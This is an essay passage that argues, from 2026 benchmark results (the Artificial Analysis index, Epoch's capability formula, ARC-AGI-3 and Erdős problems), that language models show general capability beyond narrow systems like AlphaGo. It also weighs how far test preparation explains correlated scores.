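The best evidence against treating language models like AlphaGo is that one model can do many unrelated things. In late October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that it ranked first, with a score of 59, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), it came first in four of the nine tests, but other models were better at programming and office work.

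AlphaGo couldn't have attempted any of these tests. Even a model with average results on all nine can do a wider range of tasks than any Go program or ImageNet classifier could. Leaked answers and a better harness might explain some of the points on each test, but not one model's ability to take all of them with so little change.

Scores on different tests also tend to rise together. Epoch AI uses this in its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number based on many tests. The idea is roughly that

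expected score = σ( a × (C − D) )

C is the model's general capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates stronger from weaker models. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. With a set to 1, a model two units above the test's difficulty should score about 88%, and a model two units below should score about 12%. A single capability number could not predict a model's scores well if every test required a separate skill.

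One explanation for the correlation between test scores is that better training improves a general ability that all the tests require. Another is that the companies with the most money prepare their models for all the popular tests at once. This would raise all the scores together, so the correlation wouldn't show how the models would do on a test they weren't prepared for.

A test that is hard to prepare for can help distinguish these explanations. When Astra came out, it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as the model it replaced and five points less than Claude Fable 5.1, according to TNW. Yet it scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness, and it solved Erdős problems that Fable 5.1 could not solve within the limit. The index did not measure something that made a large difference on unfamiliar tasks. Two solutions out of 68 are a small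 sample, but luck is unlikely because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 repeatedly.

Artificial Analysis has since changed its set of tests. In the scores reported by Tom's Hardware, Astra is now eight points ahead of Fable 5.1 instead of five behind. Both results come from the same company and cover a wide range of tasks, so a model's place in such a ranking depends a lot on the choice of tests. Astra made large gains on new games and open mathematics problems, but TNW reports that it did worse than its predecessor on several other tests, including customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents.

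Benchmarks designed to resist preparation have not stayed difficult for long. Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in the year of that test's first competition, and people and AI systems solved a quarter of the 68 Erdős problems within three months of their selection. Leaked answers can't explain Astra's own Erdős proofs, because no answers existed. The proofs are evidence that general-purpose models can handle problems their developers hadn't solved. That ability is much closer to Chollet's developer-aware generalisation than winning at Go is.

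Both tests still suit current training methods, because a computer can tell when the model has succeeded. Developers can therefore give a model unlimited practice on other games and proofs, even if they can't give it the actual test. Adamczewski and Bloom add that their test measures only the ability to solve problems, whereas mathematicians admired Erdős as much for the questions he asked. Someone had to choose the 68 problems and state them precisely before Astra could begin.
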